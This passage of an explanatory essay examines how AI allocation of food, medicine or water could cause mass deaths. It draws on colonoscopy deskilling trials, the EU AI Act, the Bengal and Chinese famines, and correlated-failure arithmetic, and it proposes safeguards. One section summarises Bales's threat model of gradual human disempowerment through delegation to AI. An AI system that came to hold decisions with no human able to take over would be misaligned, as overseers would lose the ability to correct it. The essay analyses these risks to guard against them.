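Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with colonoscopies without AI in the following three months, when the doctors were using it for some other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

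| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before routine use of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After routine use began | 648 | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, and each period was short. Differences in the patients, the season or other conditions at the centres could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have used AI for particular kinds of patients, leaving a different group for the unassisted procedures.

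A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the proportion of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

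| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last columns were not statistically significant. After the AI was removed, experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had 0.93 times their original odds of finding a growth (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A loss that large therefore looks unlikely given the Norwegian results, at least after AI is removed, but a smaller one is still possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14.

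Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. For an allocator, the Polish situation is closer to a computer failure, when staff must suddenly work without a system they used the day before, while the Norwegian one is closer to an agency giving up automation permanently. Averaging results over many procedures could also hide a drop in performance in the first few days after AI is removed, which are the most important in an emergency.

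Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

These studies can't show how quickly people lose the ability to allocate medicine or ambulances. A doctor who uses AI still moves the instrument and looks at the screen during every procedure, but an official whose program makes every allocation may get no practice. Even people with practice need records, as London's dispatchers found in 1992 when they had to take over without their paper ones.

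### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that prioritise emergency calls or patients, systems that help decide who can receive essential public benefits, and safety components in the water supply.

Companies that supply these systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must help that person stay alert to automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If regulators enforce these duties well, an employer could not easily meet them by naming a human reviewer and penalising her for disagreeing with the system.

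The Act would not apply to every case of automated allocation. It doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to London's 1992 dispatch program. For water, it covers AI that helps keep the supply safe, which may not include a forecast used to divide water between farms and cities.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, including those used for emergency triage and benefits, must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).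 Triage software that counts as a medical device may get the later date.

Human oversight alone would not have revealed the bias in the American risk score, because even a trained doctor with full authority would have seen only a few patients. The Act's rules on data and testing are more likely to catch such an error. However, the European Commission lists data governance alongside human oversight among the high-risk requirements, so it faces the same delay. The amending law does make bias audits easier by giving more organisations a legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The researchers needed data on patients' race to find that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

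## How misallocation could reach the scale of mass deaths

None of the automated systems examined so far has a proven death toll in the thousands. Famines have killed millions, sometimes while there was enough food elsewhere in the country. In Bengal in 1943 and China in 1959–1961, people made the allocation decisions and corrected their mistakes too late.

### Did Bengal have enough food?

In *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that famines often happen without a significant fall in the food supply per head. He focused on people's entitlements, meaning the food they can legally obtain by growing it, buying it or claiming it from the state. Suppose a labourer spends his weekly wage of 10 rupees on 10 kg of rice. If the price quadruples and his wage rises by half, he can afford only 3.75 kg, even if the shops have as much rice as before.

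Sen's best-known example is the 1943 famine in Bengal, British India, which killed an estimated two to three million people. In his account, wartime spending increased the demand for food, and prices rose fourfold while rural wages lagged far behind. The government made this worse by buying rice in the countryside to sell cheaply in Calcutta, where many people worked in war industries. Traders and frightened families also held rice back.

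The historian Mark Tauger challenged Sen's figures in a 2011 exchange in the New York Review of Books. He said they came mainly from crop forecasts, and that a fungal disease had destroyed much of the rice crop in late 1942. Sen replied that he had used corrected figures from the official famine inquiry, along with other estimates. By these figures, the food supply per person was higher in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. He also pointed out that the crop data on the disease came from research stations in only two of Bengal's 27 districts.

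Each of them found a real weakness. The inquiry had mainly corrected the figures for the area planted with rice. It still relied on officials' estimates of how the season's yield compared with a normal one, so if the officials had underestimated the disease, the corrected total would also be too high. But Tauger's evidence can't provide a total for the province, because it consists of losses at two stations and weather records that suggest the disease spread widely.

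*‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes how officials in Bengal blamed hoarders and searched for their rice stocks in June and August 1943. The search used 30,000 temporary workers in the countryside and 2,850 officers in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. In the districts, they found just over 300,000 tons, about 12 days' food for the province, and almost none of it was surplus. Calcutta had enough for about a month.

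Ó Gráda concludes that the shortage was real, though its size is uncertain. Estimates at the time ranged from one million to about 2.4 million tons, compared with normal consumption of 9.3 million. He thinks that Bengal could have coped in peacetime, and that the famine happened mainly because the war cabinet in London refused to divert enough ships to bring food.

Even on this account, distribution had a large effect on who died. The harvest fell most in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, where many districts normally depended on rice from elsewhere. The government planned to bring in 370,000 tons from the rest of India in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. Neighbouring provinces restricted exports to protect their own supplies. In June 1943, rice cost nearly five times as much in one Bengal market as in a market in Sind,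 on the other side of India.

Officials also stuck to the wrong explanation. When Bengal's governor reported that the search had found only 100,000 tons in large stocks, the viceroy in Delhi took this as a sign of how much food was available. H. S. Suhrawardy, the minister for civilian food supplies, later said he had avoided talking about a shortage because doing so would have increased panic and hoarding. By the time he accepted how serious the crisis was, he couldn't use the Famine Codes, the government's standard relief procedure, because there wasn't enough food for the rations they required.

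### China's fixed grain quotas

China's famine of 1959–1961 is a clearer case of misallocation. It killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate that rural areas still had 2,329 calories per person per day after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest. They put the average requirement at 804 calories for survival and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. The survival figure seems low, but the rural average exceeded even the higher figure. Mass starvation was possible only because some areas had far less than others.

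The government tried to take all the grain that each area didn't need for food and seed. It set each area's quota in advance, using past harvests. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so in practice the quotas relied on figures two or more years old. Collectors took the grain in October and November, and villages had to hand over the full quota even if the harvest had been poor.

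Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. A bad year comes one year in five and cuts both harvests by 20%. The government chooses fixed quotas that would give all three places the same amount on average:

| Tons | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
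| Quota taken or received every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, the country has 336 tons and needs 300, but people starve in Region A, which grew the most food. With the real harvest figures, an allocator could have given each place 112 tons.

The records from 19 provinces show a similar pattern. Provinces that grew more grain per person had higher mortality during the famine, but not in ordinary years. During the famine, a province that grew one standard deviation more grain per person had mortality about half a standard deviation higher. Because officials had exaggerated harvests in the famine years, the researchers estimated production from weather, land and rural population, using a model fitted to other years.

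The pattern also appears across 511 counties. In the 1990 census, counties with better growing conditions had fewer survivors born around the time of the famine. By most measures, the more productive provinces were less zealous during the Great Leap Forward, the government's drive to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly, so political zeal doesn't explain this result.

To estimate how many deaths the quotas caused, the researchers calculated the gap per person between the harvest the government expected in each province and the actual harvest. Mortality rose as the gap grew. They then predicted how many people would have died if the gap had been zero everywhere, as it would be if quotas adjusted to the harvest. Inflexible quotas accounted for 32% to 43% of the excess deaths, depending on which other factors the calculation included. Across the full range of estimates of the death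 toll, that is roughly 5 million to 19 million people.

This is a rough estimate, as the researchers acknowledge. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that flexible quotas would also have left less grain for the cities, and the gap depends on a guess at how officials used past harvests to predict later ones. The remaining deaths had other causes. An earlier study cited by the researchers attributes about 16% of all the deaths to political radicalism, which led some provincial leaders to take more grain.

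The quotas killed so many people because they concentrated the loss of food in a few areas. The average production gap during the famine was 14.9 kg of grain per person. The model predicts that there would have been hardly any extra deaths if every province had faced that gap, because people can survive a small cut in food.

### Why people did not correct the quotas

The Chinese quota system followed a fixed rule, like the one that supplied Zambia's clinics. People ran every stage of it but still failed to correct it in time. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns about famine in July 1959, months before the autumn collection, but other leaders didn't believe him. A political purge had removed many of the statisticians who could have checked the figures. The small committee that made most decisions about grain had met twice a week, but Mao had cut its meetings to six a year.

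Rural families had few ways to make up the shortfall, because the government had banned private grain stores and food markets and stopped peasants from moving away. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to feed about 158 million people for a year at 1,871 calories a day.

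A computer that estimated each harvest from satellite images could have shortened the two-year delay, so this famine is partly an argument for better automation. But the government ignored its own defence minister and might have ignored the computer's estimates as well. Local leaders sometimes hid grain to keep it and sometimes exaggerated the harvest to win favour. The fixed quotas gave them less reason to lie, because the quotas didn't depend on their latest reports. An AI system that adjusted quotas to local reports would give them that reason again.

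### The argument about AI

For an AI allocator to cause deaths on this scale, five things would probably have to be true:

1. **Wide delegation:** AI decides where food, medicine or water goes for a very large number of people.
2. **A shared error:** the same mistake affects many places at once.
3. **Late detection:** nobody recognises the problem in time.
4. **No working fallback:** people can't take over the allocation by hand.
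5. **No spare supply:** extra stock doesn't exist or can't arrive before people die.

Several writers defend parts of this argument. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) examines how AI could cause a polycrisis, in which several kinds of harm make one another worse. If a cyberattack on food deliveries and a wave of false rumours would each kill ten people on their own but 100 together, the interaction accounts for 80 of the deaths.

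Bales gives the most direct argument about the danger of a shared error. An AI system could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still do more harm, if it supports a complex network that one failure can bring down. He also warns about the systemic disempowerment of humanity. In one version of this idea, called gradual disempowerment, people could lose control by handing over one decision after another, without any AI trying to seize power. Each step might be sensible for the agency that takes it, but after many steps there may be nobody left with the skill or authority to take over from the AI.

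Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study. He assumes that AI will become much more capable and widespread, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways it might reduce these harms. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are. The catastrophe he describes is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. A misallocation that killed ten million people would fall far short of that, so it could happen even if Bales's full scenario never does.

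Mohammed Alzuhair (2026), in *Replacing Humans With Machines Is Leaving Truckloads of Food To Rot*, mainly argues that food companies are dropping manual procedures to save money and no longer training staff to override their computers. If a digital system can't verify a shipment, nobody can legally sell or distribute it, even when the truck is loaded and the driver is waiting.

The world has only a few months of stored food, according to Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*. The paper covers disasters such as an extreme solar storm that destroys electricity grids, which would also stop fertiliser production and transport. An allocation error would be much easier to reverse, because the farms, trucks and food would still be there.

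### Objections to the argument

All five conditions have to hold at once, which is the most obvious objection to this scenario. The conditions probably aren't independent, though, because wide delegation makes a shared error more likely and gives staff less practice at working by hand. If they were independent and each had a 30% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If delegation had a 30% chance and each of the other four then had a 60% chance, the total would be 0.3 × 0.6⁴, or 3.9%, which is 16 times as high. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good enough data to estimate the real ones.

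A second objection is that people would notice. Hungry people complain, journalists report it and politicians want to be re-elected. Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies for these reasons. Ó Gráda cites later supporting research on Indian states, which found that governments gave more generous disaster relief where more people read newspapers and elections were more competitive. China had no free press, and Bengal had wartime censorship. News of a devastating cyclone in Bengal in October 1942 took nearly two weeks to reach a senior minister.

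This objection is strong for rich democracies with several food suppliers, but weaker for a country at war or under a dictatorship, where an AI system might also help the government hide a failure. It also assumes that people can recognise a bad allocation, which is hard when all they see is an empty shelf.

Finally, AI might prevent more deaths than it causes. Most of the human allocators in this history worked with outdated figures and slow communications, and better forecasts could have saved many lives. But even if AI allocation saved lives on average, it could still cause a much worse disaster.

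### One shared model in 1,000 districts

Suppose a country has 1,000 districts, and in any season each district's own allocator has an independent 1% chance of missing a serious shortage. In a typical season, about ten allocators miss one. More than 20 do so in fewer than one season in 500, so the other districts can plan to help.

Now suppose one model serves all 1,000 districts and has a 1% chance each season of missing the shortage in all of them at once. The model still misses an average of ten districts a season, but the misses all fall in about one season in 100, when no district has a neighbour with food to spare.

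The difference in deaths can be enormous. In this table, 1,000 people die in each missed district that gets no outside help, and there is enough spare stock to rescue 20 districts a season. The middle column shows ten independent models that each serve 100 districts:

| | Separate allocators | Ten models | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average districts missed per season | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Seasons with no failure | almost none | 90% | 99% |
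| Deaths when one model fails | not applicable | 80,000 | 980,000 |
| Average deaths per season | fewer than 3 | about 8,100 | 9,800 |

Using ten models reduces the average number of deaths by less than a fifth, because the spare stock is far too small to cover even one failure. But it makes the worst likely disaster much smaller, since the chance that all ten fail in the same season is negligible, provided they really are independent.

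Allocators don't have to share a model completely for this to matter. If the failures of any two districts have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number of districts missed is

$$Np(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of districts and $p$ is each district's chance of failure. With 1,000 districts and a 1% chance, the standard deviation is about 3 when failures are independent. A correlation of only 0.05, which could come from using the same weather data, raises it to about 22. When every district shares the same fate, it is about 99.

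A good safety record would be weak evidence against this risk. The shared model has a 60% chance of going 50 seasons without a failure (0.99⁵⁰). Over that period it would look much safer than the separate allocators, which would have missed about 500 district shortages in total.

The example is unfavourable to shared models, since a single model might fail less often. If it failed in one season in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the average number of deaths would fall to 980 a season. That is still hundreds of times the figure for separate allocators, whose failures are small enough for neighbours to fix. The assumption that neighbours will help can also fail, as it did in Bengal, where neighbouring provinces had rice and kept it.

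### How close today's systems are to this

AI doesn't yet control supplies widely enough to meet the first condition. In Sierra Leone and at the World Food Programme, people still make the final decisions. Alzuhair says official reviews have found AI and data tools at most stages of the British food system, where companies use them to forecast demand, prioritise shipments and manage stock. But many separate tools that each do part of the work are much less dangerous than one system that controls all of it.

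Shared errors are already common in simpler systems. Zambia's formula ignored the malaria season in every clinic that used it, and China's quotas used old harvest figures everywhere. AI systems from different companies could also share mistakes if they learned from the same records or adapted the same underlying model. But two copies of one language model don't always make the same mistakes, as the agent bullwhip in the Beer Game showed. Random mistakes like these may partly cancel out across districts, but mistakes caused by a fact missing from the training data won't.

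In several of the worst cases, the delay came after somebody had noticed the problem. Malawi's experts could see the ruined maize while the drought model counted almost nobody as affected. Peng warned about famine before China collected the 1959 harvest, and a few officials in Bengal were predicting famine by March 1943. So early detection won't be enough if the people who receive the warning don't trust it or lack the power to act on it.

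The best recent evidence on fallbacks in the food supply comes from cyberattacks. In 2021 ransomware, which locks a company's computers until it pays, hit the meat company JBS. Its plants stopped working although the animals, staff and equipment were there. Some Australian farmers overrode the systems, but Alzuhair says problems were widespread. In more recent attacks on American grocery and food distribution networks, online ordering failed and deliveries were late even though food was in stock. The 2025 attack on UNFI, a large American food distributor, caused this kind of outage.

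Alzuhair also describes a possible longer failure, in which the computer's records would stop matching what was on the shelves within days and staff would have to step in after about 72 hours. He calls this a stress test, not a prediction, and gives no data to support the 72-hour figure.

These incidents show that food can be available and still not be distributed. They are weak evidence that such failures could cause mass starvation, and Alzuhair doesn't report any deaths from them. People notice an outage immediately, and most can eat what they have at home or go to another shop. A system that keeps running but sends food to the wrong places could do more damage because people may take much longer to notice the error.

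Famine also usually takes months. China collected the 1959 harvest in the autumn, and mortality peaked the following spring. A short outage is therefore much more dangerous if it interrupts insulin or clean water than if it interrupts food. Bales cites a 2017 ransomware attack that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but that figure doesn't measure harm to patients.

### Which safeguards would break the chain

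A safeguard can prevent a disaster by making any one of the five conditions false. Reserves deal with the lack of spare supply. Denkenberger and colleagues say that storing years of food would be too expensive and would worsen hunger while governments built up the stock. Protection against an allocation error requires much less, because the reserve only has to last until somebody corrects it:

weeks of stock needed = weeks to notice + weeks to decide + weeks to deliver

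In Zambia, a delivery took about six weeks to reach a clinic. If officials also needed four weeks to notice an error and two to agree on a solution, the clinic would need 12 weeks' stock to avoid running out.

The stock also has to be in the right place. China had millions of tons of grain in reserve while people starved, so a central store may be useless if the same officials control both the allocation and the reserve. After the famine, the government cut its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, which left more food in the villages. Production per person later fell by 5% to 10% several times without causing another famine, though these falls were smaller than the 15% drop in 1959.

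Minimum allocations limit the damage from a shared error. In the example with two regions and a city, suppose collectors had to leave the first 100 tons in each region. In the bad year they would take 100 tons from Region A instead of 106. Region B would still have 107, and the city would get 129. Nobody would starve, and the government wouldn't need a better forecast. Collectors could enforce the minimum by checking the storehouse, without relying on a report from the village. The rule would fail if the whole country had less than 300 tons, since no allocation could then meet every minimum.

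A second, independent forecast makes late detection less likely. If one model misses a national shortage in 1% of seasons and a second has an independent 1% chance of missing it, both miss it in one season in 10,000. But if they use the same data, and the second misses half of the shortages that the first misses, both fail in one season in 200. An agency should therefore choose a second forecast that uses different information, such as market prices or a survey of meals, even if it is less accurate on average. The forecast also needs to go to somebody who can act on it. In Bengal, the search for hoards was an independent check, but officials explained away its results for months.

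Using several models makes it less likely that one mistake will affect everybody, although it can make coordination harder. In the Beer Game, firms that trained separate models did worse than firms that shared one. An agency could keep one model and introduce each new version in a few districts first. That would expose a software fault quickly, but it wouldn't reveal a weakness that appears only in a rare drought.

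To address the missing fallback, Alzuhair recommends that trained staff with the authority to override automated systems practice doing so regularly. He doesn't cite any trials of such drills in the food industry. Practice may also slow the loss of skill that some doctors seem to have suffered after they began working with AI. Denkenberger and colleagues propose a backup radio network so that people could coordinate without electricity or the internet, but say many of the emergency measures they discuss are still theoretical and need testing.

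A drill in one district can give false confidence in a paper fallback. Suppose a central office can handle 50 paper orders a day and each district sends ten. If one district's computer fails, the office can clear its orders the same morning. If all 1,000 districts switch to paper at once, the office receives 10,000 orders on the first day, which would take 200 days to process. To find out whether the fallback would work in a shared failure, an agency would have to practise with many districts on the same day. It could also avoid the bottleneck by letting each district allocate its own stock when the centre can't respond.
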